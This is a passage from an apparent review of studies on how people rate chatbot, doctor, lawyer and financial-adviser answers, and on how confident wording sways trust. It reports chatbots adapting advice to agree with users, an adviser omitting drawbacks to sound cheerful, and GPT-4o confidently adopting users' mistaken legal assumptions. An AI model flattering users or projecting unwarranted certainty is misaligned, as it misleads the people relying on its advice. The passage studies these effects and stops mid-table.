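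Participants' reasons were mostly about what a medical consultation is for. Many did not regard advice to rest as treatment. One asked, about a doctor who sends a patient home without a tablet, "why would I take time from work and go to the doctor?" Another said that after consulting Verity they would have to see another doctor for "some real treatment". Others compared the advice with their own experience, and one said their doctor always gave antibiotics for a fever. Only two of the 100 said they preferred Verity because antibiotics don't work on viruses.

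Some participants also called Max smarter, more human and more empathetic, although the two chatbots' conversations were nearly identical until the treatment advice. One person knew that zinc was a recognised treatment for diarrhoea but still accepted Max's advice because Max "seems smarter". Hosking and colleagues had suspected a similar spillover among their raters.

Verity had given no reason for withholding the drugs patients expected. For a second group of 100 people, the researchers added a sentence or two of explanation to Verity's answers. For the cold, for example, they explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't one. With these explanations, only 15% chose Max at least twice, and the share who chose Max every time fell from 23% to 2%. The explanations made the accurate answers more persuasive and a little longer, but no less restrained.

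The effect may be smaller in real use, because participants read the note beside the treatment it argued against, whereas someone using one chatbot sees only one answer. Some people also disliked the explanation. One said a technology "will not say wrong things" and so did not need to give extra information. A gap between the education groups remained, with a reported d of 0.74, though the accompanying test statistic implies a d of about 1.0.

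### Replies to real messages

Participants in these studies judged imaginary cases or other people's forum questions. Researchers have also used messages that patients sent to their own clinicians, often through a website or app linked to their medical records. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, took 59 such messages from Stanford's records. Thirty volunteers rated their satisfaction with the clinicians' replies and with replies from the AI system that clinicians had scored highest. The AI's replies averaged 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.05.

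The AI's replies were nearly six times as long as the clinicians', at 1,471 characters to 254. People were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, but length made no clear difference to their satisfaction with the AI's. Kim and colleagues suggest that extreme brevity may be what lowers satisfaction. If so, people dislike replies of only a sentence or two but don't want ever longer ones.

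Kim and colleagues also found that satisfaction did not always match clinicians' ratings of quality. Satisfaction with the AI's replies was highest in cardiology, while clinicians rated information quality and empathy highest in endocrinology. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because satisfaction in the two specialties differed by only 0.09 points, well within the margin of error.

In a much larger Chinese study, patients preferred the doctors' replies. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, gave GPT-4 the patients' side of 4,257 written consultations with 17 oncologists. Three other oncologists and 20 cancer patients in treatment rated both sets of replies. The patients trusted the chatbot and the physicians about equally on questions about symptoms or test results. On questions about treatment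 decisions, they rated 93% of the physicians' replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of the chatbot's.

The reviewing oncologists judged 98% of the physicians' replies on those decisions fully accurate, and 97% of the chatbot's. They rated the two equally complete, while the patients found the physicians' replies much more complete. The patients rated 70% of the physicians' replies on treatment decisions "great" or "excellent" for empathy and only 17% of the chatbot's, while the oncologists gave those ratings to 30% of the physicians' replies and 47% of the chatbot's.

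It isn't clear why the patients were so much harsher. They had all exchanged messages with oncologists before, and may have preferred a definite plan to a discussion of the possibilities. They may also have recognised the chatbot's style, although the researchers had removed its disclaimers. Each of the 20 patients rated about 425 consultations, so the results depend heavily on a few people's preferences and stamina.

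In practice, patients may rarely receive an unedited AI reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

### When a fuller answer is a better one

The simplest explanation for most of these preferences is that lay readers treat completeness and decisiveness as signs of accuracy. They can tell whether an answer is clear, covers the question and recommends something definite, but usually not whether the recommendation is right. A reader who doesn't know that ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril, for instance, can't see that anything is missing from answer A.

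The Bangalore interviews complicate this explanation, because many participants did check the advice against what their own doctors had prescribed. However, Raghunath and colleagues cite a study in which up to 45% of prescriptions at 13 Indian centres departed from standard recommendations. Having had an illness may therefore make a reader more confident in a wrong answer about it.

Preferring a fuller answer can be sensible, since fuller answers are often better by physicians' own criteria. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from GPT-4o and two specialists to 200 questions from German patients about weight-loss surgery. GPT-4o's answers were more than twice as long. Patients preferred them 64.9% of the time, preferred the specialists' answers 18.5% of the time, and otherwise had no preference.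 Another specialist, a coauthor who didn't know who had written each answer, found the two sets similar in accuracy and completeness, and gave GPT-4o's answers the top mark for overall quality more often on easy and medium questions. The patients and the expert largely agreed, so the study gives little reason to attribute the patients' preference to bias.

The same specialist corrected 13 of GPT-4o's answers and nine of the human ones. One of the 13 could have endangered a patient because it left out critical information, the kind of fault lay readers are least likely to notice. The effect of education is unclear. Less educated patients preferred the chatbot more strongly, according to the paper's abstract, but according to its results section, they rated the physicians' answers higher than other patients did.

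In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) also found that patients preferred fuller answers that were sound. They showed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system replies to invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. The AI's drafts tended to be longer and more detailed, and participants rated their satisfaction with them 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale. Physicians had checked the drafts for accuracy beforehand, so patients did not give up accuracy by preferring them.

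When experts rate two sets of answers as equally good, it is harder to justify patients' preference for one by its accuracy. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, 328 patients in the United States, Switzerland and Lebanon compared ChatGPT's answers about radiation risk with those of official institutions. They trusted ChatGPT's answers more, by 0.65 points on a seven-point scale, though earlier expert evaluations had found the two comparable. The patients may have preferred clearer or more reassuring writing, which has some value to a worried patient.

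Patients don't always prefer the fuller answer. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, patients with bowel disease rated answers from ChatGPT and gastroenterologists about equally overall, but preferred the gastroenterologists' answers on treatment, 4.54 to 4.21 out of 5. Their comments suggested they liked the doctors' brevity and focus. The difference on treatment was barely statistically significant, and the study tested several categories, so it could be due to chance.

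The weight-loss study also shows that an answer's length is an unreliable guide to its quality on any single question. When a patient asked how much to drink after surgery, GPT-4o gave an amount and added practical advice the specialist had left out, to take small sips and avoid carbonated drinks. When another asked whether an antibiotic was safe to take, GPT-4o wrote more than the specialist but gave general cautions about allergies and side effects. The specialist explained that a gastric bypass can reduce how much of a drug the body absorbs, and that this antibiotic should still work well enough.

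## Preferences for legal and financial advice

In most of the medical studies, the chatbot wrote more than the doctor, so readers who liked its answers may have liked them partly for their length. In the main study of legal advice, *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and UK lawyers answered the same questions in one paragraph each. The lawyers wrote more, averaging 170 words to GPT-4o's 124, but lay readers were still slightly more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice.

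The 18 questions covered traffic, planning and property law, areas where people in an earlier survey had said they were likely to consult a chatbot. The researchers based them on posts to a Reddit forum for legal advice in the UK. Three lawyers, one for each area, answered the questions without pay and without seeing GPT-4o's answers. One was an author of the paper.

In the first experiment, 100 UK residents each read nine answers by GPT-4o and nine by lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them knew whether GPT-4o or a lawyer had written each answer. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 78 new people, none of whom knew who had written the answers.

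| Condition | GPT-4o | Lawyers | Effect size (dz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, author hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| First experiment, author shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 |
| Second experiment, author hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The statistic dz is a version of Cohen's d for cases where the same people rate both sources. It divides the average gap between the two ratings by the standard deviation of the individual gaps, so a small gap that most people share can produce a sizeable dz. If the individual gaps follow a bell curve, a dz of 0.55 means that about 71% of participants gave GPT-4o the higher average rating, and a dz of 0.37 means that about 64% did. The preference was mild, with average gaps of half a point and a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale, where readers rated both sources at around 7.

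When labels told participants who had written the advice, the gap shrank to 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance. The lawyers gained more from the labels than GPT-4o did. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people felt they ought to trust a lawyer over a machine, much as a doctor's name raised trust in some medical answers. However, the evidence that the labels narrowed the gap is weak. The researchers calculated that the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if the labels affected the gap as if they did not.

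A third experiment tested whether people could tell GPT-4o's texts from those written by lawyers. Another 110 participants rated each text on a scale from "definitely LLM generated" to "definitely lawyer generated". Given one text of each kind, they would have ranked them correctly 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some participants in the earlier experiments may therefore have suspected that GPT-4o's answers came from an LLM and preferred them anyway.

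Three of GPT-4o's 18 answers opened with a phrase such as "As a lawyer". The researchers removed these openings only for the third experiment, so in the first two, some readers who didn't know who wrote the answers may have thought that a lawyer was addressing them. This can't account for much of the preference, because the phrase would have had to add about three points to each of the three answers to produce the whole half-point gap.

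### The fence and the speed bump

One of the planning questions illustrates the difficulty a lay reader faces. A homeowner is putting up a fence, and the neighbour objects to the colour. The council has refused planning permission, ruled out any colour and insisted on basic timber instead of the metal the homeowner wanted. The homeowner asks for advice that refers to UK law.

GPT-4o's answer accepted the council's refusal and advised the homeowner to comply to avoid fines, ask about alternatives and consult a specialist. The lawyer first considered whether the homeowner needed permission at all. Under a 2015 order, a fence needs no permission if it meets certain requirements, which concern height, not material or colour. The lawyer added that limits on material and colour may apply if the house is a listed building or stands in a national park or conservation area, and that ignoring them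 can lead to enforcement and even be a criminal offence.

If none of the exceptions applies, the homeowner may be free to build the metal fence, and someone who followed GPT-4o's advice could have given it up unnecessarily. But a reader who doesn't know about the 2015 order can't tell that GPT-4o left out the most important point. The answer also looks legally authoritative. For example, it cites section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, although that section deals with agreements that developers make with councils in connection with planning permission.

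In a similar case, the writer's father had got stuck on a speed bump and run away from an angry driver. He later received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted this garbled reference and explained that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer concluded that the ticket probably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaches of local traffic orders, such as waiting restrictions. The father may have committed that offence when he left the car. If the lawyer is right, GPT-4o offered a defence to the wrong charge.

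Nobody scored the answers for accuracy, so the ratings don't show whether readers preferred worse advice. Schneiders and colleagues considered accuracy irrelevant to their question, which was about willingness to act, and they recommend that legal experts check the answers in future work. The ratings are also averages over all 18 questions, so they don't show how readers rated the fence answers. The two examples do show that an answer can confidently adopt the questioner's mistaken assumption without any obvious penalty in lay ratings.

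One of the researchers' two explanations for the preference is that readers mistook complexity for quality. GPT-4o's text was harder to read, averaging 72 on the Lix scale, which rises with longer sentences and words, while the lawyers' text averaged 57. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the medical evidence, since participants in Shekar and colleagues' study found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors'. Neither difficulty nor ease of reading would be a general explanation if people prefer harder text in legal answers and easier text in medical ones.

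The other explanation is that lawyers hedge more than chatbots. They tend to present both sides and avoid firm conclusions, because bad advice can damage their reputation, lose them their licence or lead to a negligence claim. A chatbot faces none of these risks, and it often writes with more certainty and a tidier structure. The fence answers fit this explanation well, because GPT-4o gave an instruction where the lawyer gave a set of conditions. Another published pair fits less well, because GPT-4o also said that the outcome would depend on the specifics when asked about a landlord who had verbally allowed a dog and then pointed to a "no pets" clause.

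The experiments can't separate these explanations because the researchers deliberately left the length and complexity of the advice unchanged. They also note that lawyers rarely give advice in a single paragraph, and that the lawyers in their study sometimes took days or weeks to reply. In practice, a solicitor would ask whether the house was listed before advising on the fence. Using one question and one short answer leaves out that exchange, so it probably understates what a lawyer can offer.

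### Law professors as raters

People trained in law should notice more of this. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest blind comparison with expert raters. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools, who all teach contract law from the same textbook, submitted questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others, spending no more than about three minutes on each and doing no research if possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which draws on documents that a user supplies (here, the textbook), answered the same questions. The researchers told both systems to keep to the professors' usual length, ideally about 90 words.

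The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, some of which compared the two systems with each other, and picked the answer they would rather give to a student. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. Every professor favoured the AI overall, and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%. Professors could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning, and the harm rate was 3.5% for the AI's answers and 12.1% for the professors' answers.

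Because the answers were of similar length, this is a better test of content than most of the medical comparisons, though it doesn't remove the effect of style altogether. Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of the text, including length, structure, confident tone and ease of reading, and checked which were associated with winning. Longer answers won more often even within the narrow range allowed. Answers that were easier to read won less often, which fits the idea that complexity impresses people, including experts in this case. Confident tone had no significant positive link with winning. The seven features together predicted a smaller advantage for the AI than it had, so the professors were probably responding in part to what the answers contained. But the measures rely on surface features such as particular words and sentence length, so they would miss an answer that sounds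 certain without using typical words of certainty.

The human answers were a modest standard, as they were in the Reddit study of doctors. The professors answered in three minutes without research, which is less preparation than they would give a class. They also differed widely from one another. The least successful won 3% of contests against the AI and the most successful won 51%, and the harm rate ranged from 1% for one professor's answers to nearly 40% for another's. A comparison with lawyers therefore depends heavily on which lawyers take part, and most studies recruit very few. Schneiders and colleagues had one for each area of law. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) used a single junior lawyer as the human baseline, which its author acknowledges as a limitation.

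The sixteen professors also appear to be among the paper's authors, although loyalty to their profession would have pushed them towards their colleagues' answers. A more important limit is that students asked what a doctrine means, how a well-known case came out or who would win an imaginary dispute with all the facts supplied. No one had a real dispute at stake, and the answers didn't depend on facts that the questioner had left out. The preference may well have been deserved on questions like these, just as the chatbots' advantage on general medical questions may have been, but it is weaker evidence about advice to a client.

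The professors chose the answer they would rather pass on, without marking either one right or wrong. Salinas and colleagues argue that this is the proper test where two opposing answers can both be good. They report that professors who saw the same pair agreed more often than a shared liking for AI answers alone would produce, around 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on hypothetical cases. This suggests a common standard, but that standard could still reflect a shared weakness for certain kinds of prose.

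Lawyers agree only moderately when they grade legal answers against a scale. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade written legal answers, lists a weighted kappa of 0.49 among experts who scored models' answers to Swiss law exams. For solutions to German legal cases, the reliability of a single grader was 0.63 on a similar scale. In another project, legal experts' agreement about correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when they judged an answer one legal point at a time. Physicians also agreed well when they graded against small, specific criteria.

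*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. A human examining committee marked the answers, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Their marks for language and style were broadly similar. But GPT-4o also gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, while the committee found many legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o had largely overlooked. GPT-4o rewarded roughly the same qualities that the fence answer displayed, citations and fluency.

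Salinas and colleagues got better results from a model judge. They asked Llama-4 Maverick, a model from Meta, to choose between the same pairs, and its choices matched those of the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor's did. They then used it to compare newer systems, and it ranked all of them above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. The two results are compatible, because predicting which of two short textbook answers professors will like differs from finding the flaw in a long legal argument. Developers who use a model as a rater in preference training would benefit from knowing which of these tasks it has been tested on.

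### A cheerful adviser and four stocks

Financial advice is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can set an investor's goals in advance and check whether the investor's choices fit them. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, did this with 64 people at a university. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious saver who wants steady dividends. An AI adviser built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks, one at a time. The participant ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each stock by how many of the investor's three preferences it met.

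The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when they match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when someone ranks at random. With four stocks and no ties, rho equals 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between a stock's positions in the two rankings. If the rankings match except that two neighbouring stocks are swapped, Σd² is 2 and rho is 0.8.

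Half of the participants tried two versions of the adviser with different personalities, without being told about the difference. The extroverted version was sociable, agreeable and open but low in conscientiousness, and the conscientious version had the opposite traits. Participants scored 0.26 on average after talking to the conscientious adviser and 0.122 after talking to the extroverted one. When the adviser had correctly picked up most of the investor's preferences, the scores were 0.365 and 0.243. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser in future (5.46 to 4.89 on a seven-point scale). Those whose preferences both versions had picked up also reported more emotional trust in the extroverted one (5.24 to 4.71).

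The numbers are too small to firmly support the claim in the paper's abstract that people preferred the worse adviser. The paper doesn't report a significant difference between the two ranking scores. If people ranked four stocks at random, two sets of 30 rankings would differ by 0.14 or more about a third of the time, so a gap of this size is unremarkable. Of the seven rating measures, only willingness to use the adviser differed clearly across the whole group. The abstract also mentions greater satisfaction, but chance could explain that difference, and the trust result comes from one of 14 comparisons. Although 31 people remained in this part of the study, the reported averages fit only 26 respondents, and 17 in the subgroup.

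The conversations suggest a plausible reason why people's liking for an adviser might not match the quality of its advice. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative words and more words of doubt. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the extroverted adviser emphasized a stock's attractions and left out serious drawbacks. Seven of the 31 participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the other as analytical but less confident. An adviser who leaves out bad news will sound surer but give the investor less information. However, the two advisers differed in warmth, assertiveness and optimism all at once, so any of these could explain why people preferred the extroverted one.

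The other half of the participants compared a generic adviser with one that used what it had learned in the interview. This comparison gave a less dramatic but slightly better-supported result. When the interview had gone well, people who used the personalised adviser scored 0.48, against 0.11 for the generic one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When it had gone badly, people who used the personalised adviser scored −0.23, which is worse than random. Yet participants rated the two advisers almost equally for trust, competence and understanding of their needs, and clearly preferred the personalised one only for the information it provided. Their ratings were mostly unrelated to the quality of the advice.

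A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes in the interview. Llama did about as well as a human expert with the growth-seeking investor, but it identified only 53% of the risk-taker's preferences, compared with the expert's 89%. Some of those failures happened because participants confused terms such as growth and value stocks. A better model won't fix that confusion by itself, and a person who doesn't know what a value stock is can hardly tell whether an adviser has recommended the right one.

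### The same financial advice in three styles

To separate the effect of style from that of content, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, prepared three versions of advice on each of eight personal finance decisions, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. They generated the AI version first, checked it, and then wrote the other two by hand with the same facts, figures and recommendation. A companion paper, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), describes the AI's style as neutral and analytical, the planner's as structured and based on principles, and the community's as informal and drawn from experience.

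The 285 US participants each rated four pieces of advice, and some saw a correct label, some a false one and some none. They then ranked all three styles for a decision they had not yet seen. The planner's style was the most preferred, even without labels. Style influenced the ratings more broadly than the labels did. An expert label mainly made people think the source knew more.

This result contrasts with Schneiders and colleagues', since people here did not favour the writing typical of a chatbot. The studies don't directly conflict, because GPT-4o's legal answers differed from the lawyers' in content as well as style, and the planner's answers in the financial study were the researchers' own imitations. Real planners in a hurry might write less attractively, as the Reddit doctors and the three-minute law professors seem to have done. People liked answers written the way they expect an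 expert to write. A chatbot can adopt that style on request, and Kapadia and colleagues warn that a professional manner can be copied without the expertise or accountability behind it.

Style, label and type of decision together accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation in people's ratings of quality, trust and willingness to rely on the advice. Adding people's other judgments of the same text, such as how clear it was or whether it acknowledged risks, raised the figure to between 69% and 83%. But the ratings and those judgments came from the same ten-item questionnaire, so a general liking for a text could have raised every answer, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their raters. The recommendation was also always the same, so the experiment can't show whether a planner's manner would make people accept a bad one.

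### Trust, reliance and real money

People rate advice on a scale, but it affects their finances only if they follow it. One measure of how much they follow it is the weight of advice. This is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who plans to save $200 a month, sees a recommendation of $300 and settles on $265 has given the advice a weight of 0.65.

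That was the average weight in an early experiment by Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT has become financially literate*. Participants worked out the monthly saving needed to reach a goal, saw GPT-3.5's answer and could then revise their own. In a pooled analysis of many advice experiments, the average weight was 0.39. People who rated their own financial knowledge as low gave GPT-3.5's advice a weight of 0.74, and those who rated it as high gave it 0.59. Participants also overestimated the model, predicting that it would score 79% on a test of basic financial knowledge when it scored about 65%. (GPT-4 scored 99% on the test in the same paper, so that particular gap has closed.)

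Participants who predicted higher test scores for GPT-3.5 did not reliably give its advice more weight, and the estimated relationship was slightly negative. What people said about the model's ability was a poor guide to how much its advice changed their answers, even in the same session and on the same subject. The savings problem was hypothetical, though, and wrong answers had no consequences for participants.

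In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, 572 people decided how to divide a real £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Participants trusted ChatGPT-5.5 far more than the human advisers (d = 0.92), but donations did not differ significantly between people advised by the chatbot, people advised by a human and people given no advice. The researchers calculated that the data were about five times as likely if the chatbot and the human advisers had the same effect on donations as if their effects differed. The comparison with no advice was less conclusive, and a real difference of a few pounds remains possible.

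Participants said that the chatbot had changed their minds slightly more than the human advisers had (d = 0.27), but their decisions showed little sign of this. People who received advice had stated a provisional amount before the chat, and that amount strongly predicted what they finally gave. Stating it may have made them less inclined to change it.

People may have liked the chatbot so much yet changed their plans so little partly because it tended to agree with them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested much smaller sums, as the human advisers did, apparently because it adapted to the person it was talking to. Participants rated the more agreeable advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative.

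High ratings are therefore poor evidence that an adviser has influenced anyone. But the lack of influence in this experiment doesn't mean that trusted chatbots are harmless. Jones and colleagues' chatbots, which argued for a definite answer that was sometimes wrong, did change people's minds. Preference training doesn't depend on influence. If a rater prefers the chatbot's advice but donates exactly what they had planned, a reward model will still learn from that preference.

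Deciding how much to donate also differs from the questions that people take to a doctor, a lawyer or a financial planner. There is no correct amount to give to a malaria charity, and although an adviser can supply facts about mosquito nets, nobody knows better than the donors how generous they want to be. Whether the homeowner needs permission for the fence, however, depends on the law and not on what the homeowner wants, so someone who doesn't know the law has to rely on somebody who does. If people rely on advice more when they feel they know less, as they did in Niszczota and Abbas's experiment, the donation result probably understates how much a trusted chatbot could sway them on a professional question.

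The trust gap is also hard to generalize to professional advice because the human advisers were other participants, who had no expertise in charities or money and wrote very little. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human, although the main results were the same when the researchers left out the doubters. These advisers were much easier to outperform than a solicitor. When GPT-4o competed with real lawyers and readers didn't know who had written what, its lead was equivalent to a d of roughly 0.4 in the first experiment and 0.2 in the second.

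## Confident wording against hedged wording

Comparing whole answers rarely isolates the effect of assertiveness. Psychologists isolated it long before chatbots by inventing human advisers who differed mainly in how sure they sounded.

### Human advisers

The confidence heuristic is psychologists' term for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) tested it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* by asking college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who both estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

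The students also thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct calls. Suppose one adviser gives a stock a 65% chance of rising and another gives it 95%. If it rises, both were right about the direction, but the second seems more right. If it falls, both were wrong, and the second was much further off. Someone who assumes that surer advisers are right more often will overlook how far off they are when they are wrong.

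Not everyone takes confidence as a sign of expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people a short test made of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to allow certainty. The pattern appeared in financial advice, product performance and sports. Thoughtful raters may still favor overconfidence, though. Price and Stone found that students who enjoy thinking were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser.

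### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can express doubt about their own judgment, as in "I'm not sure, but I think the stock will rise," or can confidently state the odds of an event, as in "The stock has a 65% chance of rising." In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice, predicted an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

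People rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice over the one who gave certain advice. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

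Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested confidence intervals, which are ranges that probably contain the true value. In all but one of the studies that compared forecasts with and without an interval, people were more inclined to use the adviser's forecast instead of their own when it included one, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, whose calibrated adviser also gave numerical probabilities but was less preferred. But Price and Stone's students compared moderate probabilities with extreme ones, and an adviser who says 95% may seem better informed than one who says 65%. Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with predictions stated as certain, and most people know that nobody can be certain about a future event.

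That last point makes it risky to apply the findings to professional questions. People don't expect an adviser to know next month's share prices, but they do expect a lawyer to know whether a fence needs planning permission. A lawyer who says "There's a 70% chance that you need permission" could sound as if they haven't looked it up. Palmeira and Heath's exception suggests the same problem, since even their reflective participants stopped distrusting high confidence when certainty seemed possible.

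Diagnosis is a better test, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. In a 2018 study by Bhise and colleagues, described by Medical Xpress (2018), parents imagined a doctor giving their child an uncertain diagnosis. The doctor either said something like "I'm not sure which disease this is", named two diseases it could be, or said which disease was most likely. Parents who read the explicit admission thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less willing to follow the advice. The distinction between an unsure adviser and uncertain advice therefore seems to apply to medical facts too. But every parent received an uncertain diagnosis, so the study can't show whether parents think less of a doctor who says "most likely" than of one who gives a firm answer.

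*Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, a study of audiotaped clinic visits, found that doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of visits. Patients whose doctors expressed more uncertainty were more satisfied, but those doctors also gave more information and did more to involve the patient, and the link with satisfaction was not independent of other factors. There is little other evidence. *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) describes patient-focused research on the subject as lacking, and a systematic review, *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care and Its Impact on Patient Experience*, included only 19 articles.

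### After a mistake comes to light

Confidence can also make people less credible when they turn out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. According to The Psychologist, people at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure of something false.

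In a follow-up, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) argue that people start by assuming that confidence is a valid sign of accuracy. Once they see evidence of how well someone's confidence matches the facts, they rely on that instead. On this account, the confidence heuristic is a reasonable way to judge a stranger, but it fails when a speaker's confidence is unrelated to accuracy and the listener has no way of finding that out.

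Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how an adviser's confidence and accuracy affect people's use of advice. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, and participants could revise their estimates. The adviser was about 95% confident for some participants and about 30% confident for others. Independently of confidence, the adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them by at least 20 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five.

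With that feedback, confidence helped accurate advisers, while confident advisers who were wrong got low credibility ratings. In the second study, feedback was either unavailable or costly, and confident advisers were influential whether or not they were right. Participants were also less interested in buying information about a more confident adviser's record. Confidence therefore made inaccurate advice more persuasive and made people less likely to discover that it was wrong.

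### Assertive and cautious answers from models

Hosking and colleagues studied this question in five language models, which they gave hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. One group of crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, another rated overall quality and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves, and the paper calls these checks "expert" annotations. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

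| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | The paper's authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors, while the authors reported more. For assertive answers, crowdworkers reported factual errors at about a tenth of the authors' rate. They had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60p for checking a pair of answers for several kinds of error. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes a pair. Like the participants in Sah and colleagues' second study, they had to give something up to find out whether an answer was right.

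The figures come from small samples. The reported percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. These samples are large enough to show that crowdworkers missed many errors in the ordinary and assertive answers, but too small to show that they missed any in the cautious ones or that assertive answers contained more errors than the others. The authors, who annotated the answers, knew what they were testing and could tell from the wording which answers were assertive. They acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

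Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Different people gave the two ratings, so one rater's overall impression can't have produced the link. The paper says the cause could still run either way, because a good answer may come across as more assertive. The cautious instruction also made refusals far more common, and refusing was the error that lowered quality scores most. The paper leaves refusals out of its error rates but doesn't make clear whether this correlation excludes them too. If it doesn't, part of the 0.68 may reflect raters' dislike of getting no answer.

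The cautious instruction was also odd, because it told the model to be "defensive" and to respond "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Asked how to make sloe gin, one model began "I don't know much about making sloe gin" and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A sensible rater would mark that down. In Gaertig and Simmons's terms, the experiment tested an unsure adviser rather than uncertain advice, so it can't show that raters would penalise a well-informed answer with a precise caveat. One of the five models, Command 52B, sounded less assertive than others but received similar quality ratings, which suggests that raters don't always require assertiveness.

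Chatbot answers written under an instruction to be assertive got only slightly higher quality ratings than ordinary answers, while cautious answers got the lowest ratings. Chatbots already write fairly confidently, so most of the difference in ratings may be a penalty for sounding unsure.

Hosking and colleagues' other main finding is that factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered raters' quality scores much less than refusals did. Refusals are easier to notice than factual errors, which raters have to look for.

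### From "maybe" to "I am certain"

Other researchers have changed a few words of an answer at a time. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer when it opened with a particular phrase.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
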